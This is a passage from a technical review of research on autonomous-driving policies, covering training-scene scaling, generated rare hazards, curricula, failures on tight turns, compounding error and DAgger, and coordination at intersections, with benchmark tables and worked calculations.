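If rare layouts cause many of the failures, policies should improve with more training scenes, because a larger set contains more of those layouts. The 2025 study found that the performance gap between training and unseen scenes closes by 10,000 training scenes, but it averaged over all scenes, so the result is weak evidence about uncommon ones.

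In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the exercise on harder scenes. They trained self-play policies on between 10 and 50,000 Waymo scenes, then had each policy drive one car among replayed human traffic in 200 unseen scenes, ten times per scene. The score is the share of runs in which the car reached its goal without colliding or going off-road. The table gives the results for policies trained without human driving data.

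| Training scenes | Score | At-fault collision | Any collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.312 | 46.2% | 50.1% |
| 100 | 0.598 | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 4.9% | 8.7% |

Going from 10 training scenes to 1,000 removes about 80% of the failures, but going from 1,000 to 50,000 removes only about 30% of those that remain. The at-fault rate is no better at 50,000 scenes than at 10,000, within the margin of error.

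Rare layouts do not explain this pattern very well. If 1% of scenes contain a roundabout, a set of ten scenes has about a one in ten chance of containing any, a set of 1,000 has about ten, and a set of 50,000 has about 500. Most of the improvement comes before the training set would contain more than a handful of roundabouts. In that range, the policy is more likely to be gaining ordinary competence, such as coping with junctions and traffic that differ from the few it has memorised.

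The flat part of the curve isn't evidence against rarity either, because the researchers chose the 200 test scenes for their many crossing paths rather than for unusual layouts. At a 1% rate, about two of them would be roundabouts, and going from failing both to passing both would change a policy's score by only 0.01. A better analysis would group the test scenes by layout and plot a curve for each group. If rarity is the problem, the curves for uncommon layouts should still be falling at 50,000 scenes, after those for common ones have levelled off.

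Each additional scene adds new starting positions and goals as well as a new road, so a policy trained on ten scenes has practised the same ten traffic situations repeatedly. The table therefore can't separate the benefit of new roads from the benefit of new traffic situations.

### Generating rare situations on real maps

A simulator from Applied Intuition, described in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), at least partly separates the two. It takes only the road maps from recorded data and generates everything else. The simulator places vehicles at random legal positions and discards any placement that starts with a collision. It picks each goal by following connected lanes forward, so it can assign an exit that no recorded driver took. It hides the goal from 30% of the policy's vehicles so that the policy learns to follow the road instead of relying on the goal's direction.

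It then adds hazards, including construction zones marked out with cones, clusters of crashed cars, parked buses and lorries, debris, and pedestrians who cross away from crossings. Some of the other cars follow fixed rules, with cautious or assertive settings. The simulator also varies the size and handling of the vehicles, the weights in the reward and the timing of traffic lights, so one map can supply a practically unlimited number of scenes. The policy learns from reward alone, without human driving data.

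Wu and colleagues tested one trained policy on two benchmarks built from nuPlan recordings. Both benchmarks are closed-loop with reactive traffic, and scores range from 0 to 100. On val14, which covers 14 common types of scene, the policy scored 94.19, just ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, which alters recorded scenes to create rare situations, it scored 70.87, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner. InterPlan's official set has only 80 scenes, but on a larger set of 335 the policy scored 71.31, against 61.82 for the best earlier result.

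The earlier planner that scored 63.66 is SPDM, a rule-based planner that considers 60 candidate paths at each step. With 15 candidates, it scores slightly higher on val14 (92.28 instead of 91.60) but only 42.00 on InterPlan. A planner can therefore score very well on common scenes and badly on rare ones.

Does TerraZero's gain have anything to do with road layouts? InterPlan has eight kinds of scene:

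- construction zones
- accident sites
- jaywalking pedestrians
- edging around a stopped vehicle
- overtaking with oncoming traffic
- lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic (three kinds)

All of them concern obstacles, pedestrians or other vehicles, and none changes the shape of the road. The result supports the idea that practising rare situations helps, since the generated hazards closely resemble the ones in the test, but it is not evidence about roundabouts. Even for hazards, the evidence is incomplete. Wu and colleagues credit the generated scenes partly because their small network beats far larger language models, but the direct test would be to train the same policy without the hazards and compare. On InterPlan, the policy still fails mostly by getting stuck. On the larger set it scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 97.3 for staying on the drivable area, but only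 67.1 for progress along the route.

A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to road layouts. The team trained separate policies on maps from different sources, for less time than the main policy, and tested each on both its own maps and maps it had not trained on. One policy trained on five synthetic towns from CARLA, while others trained on maps from hundreds of thousands of Waymo or nuPlan scenes. On a safety score from 0 to 1, the five-town policy averaged 0.722 and the best policy 0.740. On a measure of how closely the driving resembles human traffic, they scored 0.720 and 0.731.

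So five maps can be nearly enough if the traffic and goals on them keep changing. Much of the improvement in the 2026 table therefore probably came from new situations rather than new roads. The comparison isn't exact, because a whole town contains many junctions and a Waymo scene covers only a small area. Each average also comes from about 100 scenes per place, too few to reveal a weakness on one uncommon layout.

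The same experiment tested policies in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, an arrangement that most of the policies had not seen in training. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 there for resemblance to human traffic, and a policy whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. The maps indicate the direction of each lane, and the American-trained policy had evidently learned to follow the lanes rather than to keep right. A road arrangement can therefore be absent from training without measurable harm if the policy has learned something more general that covers it. It is still unknown whether ordinary curves and junctions teach a policy enough to handle a roundabout.

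### Choosing which scenes to practise

Another way to deal with rare layouts is to keep the dataset the same and change how often the policy trains on each scene. This is called a curriculum. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) adds one to GPUDrive. The curriculum scores each scene by how useful it currently seems, and draws high-scoring scenes more often. It also brings back scenes that it hasn't used for a while, since their scores may be out of date.

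With 1,000 training scenes, the curriculum reached 99% success on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling, and cut the training time by 77%. With 80,000 scenes, the best version needed 72% fewer steps, although simply favouring the scenes with the most vehicles worked equally well. These speedups show that uniform sampling wastes a lot of practice on scenes the policy can already handle, but a policy that succeeds in 99% of scenes still fails in 1% of them.

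The score determines which scenes get extra practice. One option is p(1 − p), where p is the share of a scene's vehicles that reach their goals, which is highest when half of them do. If one vehicle fails in a scene of two, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but if one fails in a scene of 20, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. As training goes on, this rule therefore increasingly selects scenes with few vehicles, as Koprulu and colleagues observed. Scores based on how far the policy falls short of the best achievable reward increasingly selected crowded scenes. The researchers analysed the selected scenes by number of vehicles, not by road layout, so it is unclear whether roundabouts were among them.

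Other recent proposals also select training scenes by traffic or general difficulty. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a fixed schedule that introduces denser traffic and more lane changes late in training. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest, as future work, replaying scenes in proportion to the policy's average advantage, a measure of how much better or worse its actions turn out than expected.

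Neither targets road shape, and a general measure of difficulty can miss the layouts that need attention. Under p(1 − p), a roundabout on which every vehicle fails scores 0 × 1 = 0, the same as a scene the policy has mastered. To give the policy more practice on such a scene, researchers would have to label it as a roundabout and deliberately raise its share of the training data. If they then measured failures on roundabouts kept out of training, they would also be testing whether rarity causes the failures.

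## Tight corners and ordinary turns

Cornelisse and colleagues listed tight corners and narrow lane entries with roundabouts, but described the corners and entries as "simply harder to navigate" rather than rare. Right-angle turns are common in any recording of city driving, so a policy that fails on one has probably not failed for lack of examples. Often no other vehicle is involved either.

### The path of the rear wheels

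A vehicle's rear wheels take a tighter line round a corner than its front wheels. Suppose the middle of the front axle follows a circle of radius R, and the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) is L. The rear wheels can't steer, so they roll in the direction the vehicle is pointing, at right angles to the line joining the rear axle to the centre of the turn. That line, the wheelbase and the front axle's radius form a right-angled triangle with R as its longest side, so the rear axle settles on a circle of radius

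√(R² − L²)

When the front axle of a car with a 3 m wheelbase follows a circle of 8 m radius, the rear axle runs 0.58 m inside it. For a lorry with a 6 m wheelbase, the difference is 2.7 m. *Superelevation and Body Roll Effects on Offtracking of Large Trucks* (Glauz and Harwood) gives the standard approximation for this cut-in as L²/(2R), where L is the wheelbase and R is the turn radius, so doubling the wheelbase roughly quadruples the cut-in.

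The cut-in takes time to develop fully, and in a single 90-degree corner of that radius, the lorry's cut-in reaches about 1.8 m. A lorry 2.5 m wide would then sweep a band about 4.3 m wide, which is wider than most city lanes. Its driver has to swing out before turning in, and a car alongside may occupy that space. This fits the 2025 observation that large vehicles struggled most with tight layouts and that some left the road when other vehicles crowded them. The policy receives its vehicle's length and width, so it could in principle learn to swing wide. Cornelisse and colleagues don't give failure rates by vehicle length, which would show how much of the problem comes from geometry.

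The difficulty for short cars is instead that small heading errors quickly become large position errors. A car pointing 4 degrees off course moves 0.7 m sideways over the next 10 m. A 1.9 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.8 m to spare on each side. A quarter turn with an 8 m radius is only 12.6 m long, or about two seconds of driving at 6 m/s, so there is little time to correct the error.

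### Steering in steps

Policies in simulators that represent vehicles as boxes often choose from a fixed list of steering angles, which limits how finely they can correct their heading. A car with a 3 m wheelbase needs its front wheels at 22 degrees to follow the 8 m circle. A list of 13 evenly spaced angles has six on each side of zero. If the largest is 38 degrees, a plausible limit for a car, the smallest nonzero angle is 6.3 degrees. Holding that angle for one step of 0.1 seconds at 10 m/s rotates the car by about 2 degrees, which makes it hard to drive straight. Spacing the 13 angles much more closely would fix this, but the largest would then be too small for tight corners.

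The 2025 policy's list of steering angles was evenly spaced. It is unclear how much this spacing affected the results, because Cornelisse and colleagues measure the angles at the steering wheel and don't report how far the front wheels turn in response.

Sisask and colleagues trained their policies on a map of Tartu. In early experiments their vehicles struggled to stay aligned with the road, because PufferDrive's default list contained only sharp steering angles. They replaced some of the sharpest with gentler ones, giving 0, 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 and 38 degrees on either side. The list still has 13 angles, but the smallest nonzero angle now rotates the example car by only 0.7 degrees per step. If these are angles of the front wheels, the lorry still couldn't take the 8 m corner in one sweep, because it would need 49 degrees and the list stops at 38.

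The early vehicles also took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage. Sisask and colleagues therefore limited each vehicle's grip, using a friction coefficient drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3. On a circle of 8 m radius, that caps the speed at between 7.4 and 10.1 m/s, and a vehicle that enters faster runs wide. The policy receives neither this coefficient nor a second random factor that makes each vehicle steer up to 10% more or less than commanded. With a 10% shortfall, a planned 90-degree turn would end about 9 degrees short if left uncorrected, so training under these conditions rewards correcting during the turn.

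The resulting policy still had trouble with tight turns in CARLA, sometimes stopping halfway round even though it had room to finish. It got stuck in 17% of scenarios, either in this way or in a standoff with an oncoming vehicle, and the researchers don't give separate figures for the two. They suspect that the turns were unlike those in training, since the policy never trained on CARLA's maps. That is plausible but untested. CARLA's cars also respond to steering in a more complicated way than PufferDrive's, which could leave the car at an unfamiliar angle in the middle of a familiar kind of turn. Training on CARLA's maps with PufferDrive's physics would help separate the two explanations.

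Sisask and colleagues inspected 56 failures in Waymax. In 18% of them, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car was close to the edge, turned away too sharply, and hit it with its rear end, because the bodywork behind the rear axle swings outwards as the car turns. On a real car with 1 m of bodywork behind the axle, the swing is only about 6 cm when turning at an 8 m radius, so the car has to be very near the edge for it to matter. About a third of the inspected failures were errors in positioning the car relative to the road edge rather than in dealing with traffic.

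### Ordinary turns in three simulators

The most detailed evidence on ordinary turns comes from tests of camera-based planners. Gao and colleagues built LaWanle, a benchmark of 269 left and right turns of about 90 degrees at crossroads and T-junctions. They took 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM, using only turns that the human driver in the recording had made. Scoring runs from 20 m before the junction to 5 m past it. A car fails if it leaves the drivable area, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure.

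The researchers tested six released models. UniAD, DrivoR and py123d_garage appeared earlier in this report. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are built on language models, and WA-JEPA plans using a learned prediction of how the scene will develop. The table shows the percentage of scored turns each model passed.

| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
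| AutoVLA | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| py123d_garage | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

The models' average is 36%. The human drive replays the recording, and its few failures are mostly artefacts. On Odyssey, corners of the car extend less than 0.8 m beyond the mapped drivable area, which ends short of the kerb. On HUGSIM, the replayed car hits vehicles that the benchmark added to the recorded scene.

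On Odyssey, 16 to 40% of turns, depending on the model, also count as failed because the car did not reach them before scoring ended. In about seven in ten of these cases, the benchmark had already ended the drive because the car left its route, mostly at an earlier junction. In the others, the drive hit the time limit or the car arrived too late to be scored. On HUGSIM, each car starts shortly before the junction, so nearly all of them reach it, and the models pass 52% of turns on average. Unfamiliar scenes matter too. On AlpaSim, the two released models developed on that simulator passed 54 and 66% of turns, while none of the other four passed more than 19%.

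Several of these models still have particular trouble with turns. DrivoR, WA-JEPA and py123d_garage passed 33 to 41% of turns on Odyssey but completed at least 87% of equally long stretches of straight road. Other traffic explains little of the difference, because about nine in ten failed turns involved no at-fault collision with another vehicle. Most often, the car left the road or hit a fixed object beside it.

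The same models do well on turns in open loop. NAVSIM has 2,406 test samples in which the human driver turns by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. Gao and colleagues counted a plan as successful if it turned in the same direction as the human driver, at least half as far, and broke none of NAVSIM's rules on collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The four released models with NAVSIM scores succeeded on 86 to 95% of the samples. But the car is already turning at the start of about half of these samples, and the models almost always continue a turn once it has begun. Also, as in any open-loop test, a model's earlier steering doesn't affect the situations it faces later.

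### Where a turn goes wrong

Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight different starts to find out when a turn begins to fail. The standard start is 25 m before the junction. Six others shift the car 0.5 m to either side, rotate it 3 degrees either way, or raise or lower its speed by 1 m/s. The last is 40 m before the junction. For most models, 23 to 41% of the turns had mixed results, meaning the model passed from some starts and failed from others.

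The models mostly corrected these differences on the approach. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within 2 degrees of the successful ones, but two in five of those still failed. When the researchers paired a failed drive with a successful one on the same turn, the failed car was further from the human's heading in 42 to 63% of pairs before the junction, close to the 50% expected by chance. Five metres into the junction, it was further off in 82% of pairs.

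This timing suggests that heading errors inside the junction cause the failures, but the errors could also be a symptom of something else. To test whether they are the cause, Gao and colleagues reran turns that a model had passed and rotated the car in place as it entered the junction.

| Change at the junction entry | py123d_garage | Gao and colleagues' own policy | WA-JEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
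| Rotated 4° towards the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 failed | 5 of 27 failed | 0 of 44 failed |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 failed | 0 of 26 failed | 14 of 44 failed |
| Shifted sideways by 5 cm | 0 of 34 failed | 1 of 54 failed | 0 of 88 failed |

A 4-degree rotation in the harmful direction therefore makes the model fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passes. The three failures against none for py123d_garage could be chance, but WA-JEPA's 14 against none are too many to be chance. The 5 cm shift confirms that interfering with the run does little harm by itself. The shift is too small to show whether position matters less than heading, because a 4-degree rotation puts the car 0.7 m off after 10 m of driving, while a 5 cm shift stays 5 cm. A shift of half a metre would be a fairer comparison.

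The harmful direction of rotation differs between models, so there is no single mechanism. WA-JEPA tends to miss turns. The command to turn left or right has little effect on its plan, which follows whatever road is visible ahead, so a car rotated outwards is more likely to carry straight on. When the camera images show the car rotated, the plan also rotates by more than the car did, which makes the error worse. The other two models usually fail by cutting the corner.

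In the next experiment, the researchers instead tried to rescue turns that had failed. Before each plan reached the controller, they rotated it to cancel the difference between the car's heading and the human's. The median correction was only 0.7 degrees per plan on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey, but the corrections rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued three. Correcting the car's sideways position as well as its heading rescued 32, so it gave no further benefit. This is the strongest evidence that heading matters, although the correction uses the human's path, which no model has when driving. The 42 Odyssey turns in this test were also chosen because the car had run wide, which a heading correction is well suited to fix.

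Tests gave little support to several other explanations. Giving the command to turn earlier fixed two of 39 failed turns, and planning more often did no better than a trivial change to the run. More accurate route points fixed six of 12, but a trivial change fixed four. Speed remains a possible cause. Limiting the car to the human's entry speed fixed five of 17 failed turns by the researchers' own policy on Odyssey, compared with one of 20 for the control.

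A policy's pass rate also depends on the controller, which converts its plan into steering. Gao and colleagues retested their policy on 12 Odyssey turns it had passed, using a controller that follows corrections more quickly. The policy passed only six because it cut corners, but it handled outward rotations better.

### Compounding error

The usual explanation for failures like these is compounding error, in which a policy trained on human driving drifts into states its training barely covers and makes larger mistakes there. Gao and colleagues found direct signs of this in py123d_garage. Its plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in four or five of 182 frames when it planned from the human driver's positions inside junctions, whether the images were real or rendered. When it planned from positions it had driven to itself, its plans strayed that far in eight of 69 frames.

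*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states an expert visits, and a drive lasts T steps. If each mistake were isolated, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, one mistake makes every later step wrong as well. A mistake at the first step then leads to T wrong steps, one at the second leads to T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each of these by ε and adding them up gives about T²ε/2 expected mistakes, which is within the paper's bound of T²ε.

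For a five-second turn with ten decisions per second, T is 50. If ε is 0.1%, isolated mistakes would average 0.05 per turn, while the worst case is about 1.3, roughly 25 times as many. The difference depends on how easily the driver can recover. Ross and colleagues also show that if one wrong action adds a loss of at most u when an expert takes over afterwards, the total added loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. On a straight road u is small, because a car that drifts can usually steer back, but the same mistake can be unrecoverable close to a kerb halfway round a corner.

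Errors in continuous quantities such as position can grow even faster. A 1 cm error that grows by 10% per step exceeds 1 m after 50 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that no training method can rule out exponential growth in the worst case if its only data come from an expert driving normally. The paper proposes adding noise to some of the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries. Driving may be far from this worst case, but the result explains why collecting more normal human driving is not guaranteed to solve the problem.

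This argument applies much less to the 2025 policy and the Tartu policy, because both learned by self-play and so trained in states that their own driving had produced. Their trouble with tight corners needs another explanation, such as vehicle geometry, coarse steering or a change of simulator, and LaWanle's results may not apply to them.

### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

DAgger reduces compounding error by training policies in rounds. In each round, an expert labels the states that the latest policy reaches by itself, and the next policy trains on both the old and new data. Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the time horizon T rather than T², as long as the expert can recover from a mistake without making many more and the policy can learn to match the expert in the states it reaches.

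Gao and colleagues used this method to teach turning to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps a car in its lane but isn't designed for turns at junctions. They left the vision network unchanged and trained about 5% of the model's parameters. The first stage of training used recordings of human driving. In the second, the policy drove through simulated scenes, mostly in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map labelled the states the policy reached.

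*Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues' companion paper on the same policy, explains how the labelling works. The program draws a smooth path back to the human driver's position within the lane. It tries to rejoin within 2 seconds, then 2.5, then 3, and uses the first path that keeps sideways acceleration below 4 m/s². States more than 5 m or 60 degrees off course get no path. For some of the other states, the training only penalizes plans that pass within 0.3 m of a road edge or another road user.

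The original model passed 19% of AlpaSim turns, compared with 51% after the first stage and 76% after the second. The policy also improved in the two simulators it wasn't trained in, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Leaving out the states labelled with a path back lowered the final policy's results by 9 to 15 percentage points on each benchmark. The second stage also added rules for choosing speed, but removing them made no measurable difference to turns.

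Most of the second-stage improvement on Odyssey came from reaching more junctions. On turns that the policy reached both before and after that stage, the gain was 2.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. In addition, 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes come from drives that also supplied training data. Gao and colleagues found no measurable advantage on those scenes, though their comparison could only have detected a large one.

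Turns also remain the policy's weakest point. *Lao Siji* divides 433 AlpaSim scenes by type. The second stage improved the score more on turns than on any other type, but the 80 turn scenes still account for half the points the policy loses.

### Why recovery data did not help

Small heading errors at junctions seemed to be the problem, so Gao and colleagues trained the policy on examples of them. They created these examples, called recovery data, by pushing the car off its line before and inside junctions, by up to 2 degrees or 0.875 m inside them, and labelling the way back. They trained the policy for another 12,000 steps, with a quarter of each batch from the recovery data, and compared it with a control trained for just as long on the old data alone.

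The new policy did better than the control on the kind of turn it was trained on. It completed 23 of the 27 AlpaSim turns in which the researchers pushed the car, while the control completed 14. But on turns without a push, it did no better than the control on any benchmark, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

Part of the reason is that the new policy had learned to recover by following its input route. Moving that route sideways by 1.75 m moved the policy's plan by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. This worked well in AlpaSim because the route there was accurate, but Odyssey's route often lies outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the earlier policy had driven cleanly, the new one managed only two with the supplied route, but 11 with an accurate one.

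The researchers then made the route unreliable during training, so that the policy would have to rely more on the images. As intended, the policy followed a displaced route no more than the control did, and it still recovered from 21 of the 27 pushes. Two versions, each trained three times, also raised the share of Odyssey turns passed by 8 and 9 points over the policies they started from. However, the control had gained 5 points from extra training alone, and none of the versions was measurably better than the control.

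A push may be a poor imitation of the policy's own errors. It obviously displaces a car that was otherwise on course, whereas a car that drifts on its own leaves its course through a series of plans that all seemed reasonable given what the model had learned. Unlike pushing the car, DAgger supplies labels for the states this drift produces. This explanation fits the results, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately.

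Recovery data did help in the original training, which included about 70,000 recorded moments altered to look as if the car were slightly off its path. Removing them lowered the AlpaSim score from 0.91 to about 0.84. Adding more at junctions in the later experiment brought no measurable benefit, but that experiment used a single model with a fixed vision network, and most versions were trained only once. HUGSIM is also a weak test for small differences, because its 99 turns are at just 22 places.

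Training the policy on its own mistakes also changed how it fails. At-fault collisions with other vehicles ended only about a tenth of the released models' failed turns. They ended about two-fifths of the trained policy's failed turns on AlpaSim and half of those on Odyssey, slightly more than leaving the road did in each simulator. The training labels corrected the policy's path but never included slowing down, so it got no new training in giving way.

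## Intersections and other scenes that need coordination

When two cars approach the same junction, the safe choice for each depends on what the other does next, so precise steering isn't enough. Cornelisse and colleagues linked the 2025 policy's worst collision scenes to situations that need this kind of coordination, such as letting another vehicle pass first or making room for one to overtake.

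Two vehicles need to coordinate when the safe action for each depends on what the other will do. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, gives the usual, looser definition of an interaction, in which road users interact if they seem to be responding to the possibility that both want the same space at the same time. Even by that definition, drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually don't interact, because the lights determine who goes. The 2025 simulation leaves out traffic lights, so some of its difficult intersections may be places where the human drivers didn't need to coordinate.

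### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked intersection at the same moment, their paths cross, and each can either go or wait. The table below uses the 2025 rewards of 1.0 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. A car that lets the other pass arrives two seconds later, which reduces its goal reward to 0.82 at a discount factor of 0.99. Cars that crash continue to their goals, as the 2025 rules allow.

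| | B goes | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes** | Crash: 0.25 each | A crosses first: A gets 1.00, B gets 0.82 |
| **A waits** | B crosses first: A gets 0.82, B gets 1.00 | Standstill: 0 each |

An outcome is stable if neither car could do better by changing only its own choice. The two outcomes in which one car goes and the other waits are stable. The crash is unstable because either car would have done better by waiting, and the standstill is unstable because either would do better by going.

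Nothing in the table favours one stable outcome over the other. If each car expects the other to wait, both go and crash. Human drivers usually rely on a convention, such as giving way to the right, or on a small difference, such as who arrived first.

Two copies of one policy with no such cue can't reliably take different roles. The only stable way for them to behave alike is to choose at random, going with the probability p at which going and waiting have the same expected reward:

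0.25p + 1.00(1 − p) = 0.82p

This gives p = 0.64, so the cars crash 41% of the time and stand still 13% of the time. If a crash removed both cars from the scene, leaving each with −0.75, p would be 0.39, and they would crash 15% of the time and stand still 37% of the time. Real junctions are rarely this symmetrical, so these figures aren't predictions, but in this example changing only the crash rule makes standstills more common than crashes.

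The table also assumes that both cars choose once, at the same moment. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined the timing of real drivers' choices in six datasets. They looked for moments when a car's speed differed from what the road alone required by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. In 52% of 491 Waymo events where vehicles met or crossed from different directions, both drivers' speed changes fell within 0.4 seconds of each other. In another 41%, the changes came in a clear order, and in most of these the drivers did not keep swapping the lead. At German roundabouts, clearly ordered changes (53%) were more common than near-simultaneous ones (34%).

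So the simultaneous-move table may fit about half of these Waymo encounters. In many of the others, one driver could see the other act first and respond. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove the driver did so, and a fast reaction can also look simultaneous. The 2025 policy has only part of this cue because it has no memory of how another car's speed has changed.

### Crowding, speed and following

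The 2025 list of coordination failures includes crowded scenes and fast highways, but a vehicle can crash in either without having had to coordinate with others. Two cars at an otherwise empty crossing may need more coordination than 20 cars driving steadily in parallel lanes. Crowding does create more opportunities for conflict, because 20 vehicles form 190 pairs and 10 form only 45.

Mistakes are harder to correct at higher speeds. Braking at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 12.5 m, but one travelling at 30 m/s needs 112.5 m. When a car runs into the back of a stationary highway queue, it has failed to brake in time, and there is no uncertainty about which vehicle should go first.

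Following another car is also mostly one-sided, because the driver behind has to respond to the driver ahead, who can largely ignore the car behind. Studies that count following as interaction will therefore find much more interaction than coordination. Of the 5,565 Waymo events that Li and colleagues extracted, 55% were following, 36% were merging and only 9% were crossing or head-on encounters.

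### Counting crossed paths

The simplest way to find where recorded traffic requires coordination is to count how often vehicles' paths cross. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) did this for human drivers in an early simulator built on Waymo recordings. Close to 25% of vehicles had a path that crossed at least one other vehicle's path. The paper excluded scenes with traffic lights, so lights did not decide which vehicle went first at these crossings.

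Vinitsky and colleagues trained their policy with a variant of PPO that controlled many vehicles at once. The policy was weak by current standards, reaching 71.7% of its goals and colliding with vehicles or road edges 20.3% of the time. It reached far fewer goals and collided much more often as the number of crossings rose from none to three or more. The paper shows the rates for each number of crossings only on a graph.

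In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used a similar count, but included a crossing only if the two vehicles passed the crossing point within five seconds of each other. In their 200 training scenes, 73% of vehicles had no crossings, 19% had one, 5% had two and 3% had three or more. When a self-play policy drove one vehicle among replayed human traffic, vehicles with at least one crossing collided 40 to 65% of the time. The average collision rate across all vehicles was 24%, which implies roughly 9 to 18% for those with no crossings.

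That difference is large, but path crossings are an imperfect measure of coordination. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the count misses two facing cars that turn left in front of each other, because their paths need not cross. It can also miss a driver who waits throughout the recording, since that driver's path ends before the crossing point. This gap is serious because the driver may have been waiting for another car.

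The count also includes cases that need no coordination. In one example from Cornelisse and Vinitsky, a car's path touches that of the vehicle in front. A five-second limit is also generous, because a car five seconds away at 10 m/s is still 50 m from the crossing point, far enough for the first car to pass without negotiation.

Other measures avoid some of these problems. Li and colleagues require merging or crossing vehicles to reach the shared space within one second of each other, and at least one of them to change speed noticeably. *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) compares how soon two vehicles would reach the point where their paths meet, and also measures how long vehicles wait. The waiting time can identify a driver who gave way, even if the comparison of arrival times misses that driver.

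Coordination can look rare under stricter definitions. *InterHub* (2024), which extracts interactions from several driving datasets, finds that about 3% of scenarios contain an interaction between two vehicles and about 1% contain an interaction among three or more.

The share of vehicles that need to coordinate with others affects how to judge the 2025 policy, which collided 0.5% of the time among vehicles that had to drive. If every collision involved a need to coordinate, the collision rate among vehicles with that need would be 2% if they made up a quarter of the total, but about 17% if they made up only 3%. A 2% rate would suggest that the policy usually coordinates well, while a 17% rate would suggest a serious weakness.

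A higher failure rate among vehicles that cross many other vehicles' paths doesn't prove that coordination caused the failures. A vehicle that travels further crosses more paths, but it also passes more road edges it could hit and has more distance to cover before the deadline. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare vehicles that cross different numbers of paths but travel similar distances at similar speeds in similar traffic.

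Cornelisse and Vinitsky also manually sorted the failures of a policy they had trained to stay close to human driving. The policy failed in 27 of the 200 scenes they inspected, all of which used replayed traffic. They attributed about 35% of the failures to coordination, 25% to sharp turns or awkward goal positions, and 35% to unreachable goals and other errors in the data. The coordination group contains only nine or ten scenes, and some of those collisions may have been unavoidable because replayed cars can't give way.

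### An interactivity score

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, combine several signs of interaction in a benchmark called BehaviorBench. It runs in PufferDrive on Waymo scenes, with one tested car in each. The researchers score every candidate scene with this formula:

S = λ · Σ wᵢ · min(cᵢ/τᵢ, 1)

Each cᵢ is a measured quantity, τᵢ is the value at which cᵢ receives the maximum score, and wᵢ is its weight. The multiplier λ is 1 if the tested car has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise.

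| Quantity | Weight | Value for full marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles whose recorded paths cross the tested car's path | 0.30 | 4 |
| Simulation steps with less than 3 seconds to a collision | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in acceleration, counting more when another vehicle is near | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in steering, counting more when another vehicle is near | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Vehicles within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
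| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 m |

A scene in which every quantity is at half the value that earns full marks scores 0.5 if the car has to turn and 0.25 if it goes straight on. A scene in which the car goes straight across a busy junction can therefore never score above 0.5, even if the car has to coordinate with every vehicle it meets.

The distance term introduces another possible cause of failure. Moving the goal from 20 m to 100 m away adds 0.08 to the sum, slightly more than the 0.075 for one additional crossing vehicle. Distelzweig and colleagues intend the term to favour longer scenes that need sustained planning, but a more distant goal also makes the deadline harder to meet at a given speed, even on an empty road. The terms for nearby vehicles and time to collision also capture crowding and ordinary following.

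The 1,000 highest-scoring scenes form the interactive set, and another 1,000 drawn at random form the comparison set. The interactive set leaves out scenes with goals less than 10 m away or with fewer than three vehicles. The two sets therefore differ in goal distance and number of vehicles as well as in coordination.

### Results on interactive and random scenes

BehaviorBench gives a drive a score of zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. A successful drive scores between 0 and 1, with 50% of the weight on pointing along the lane, 30% on staying near its centre and 20% on comfort. The published scores are averages multiplied by 100.

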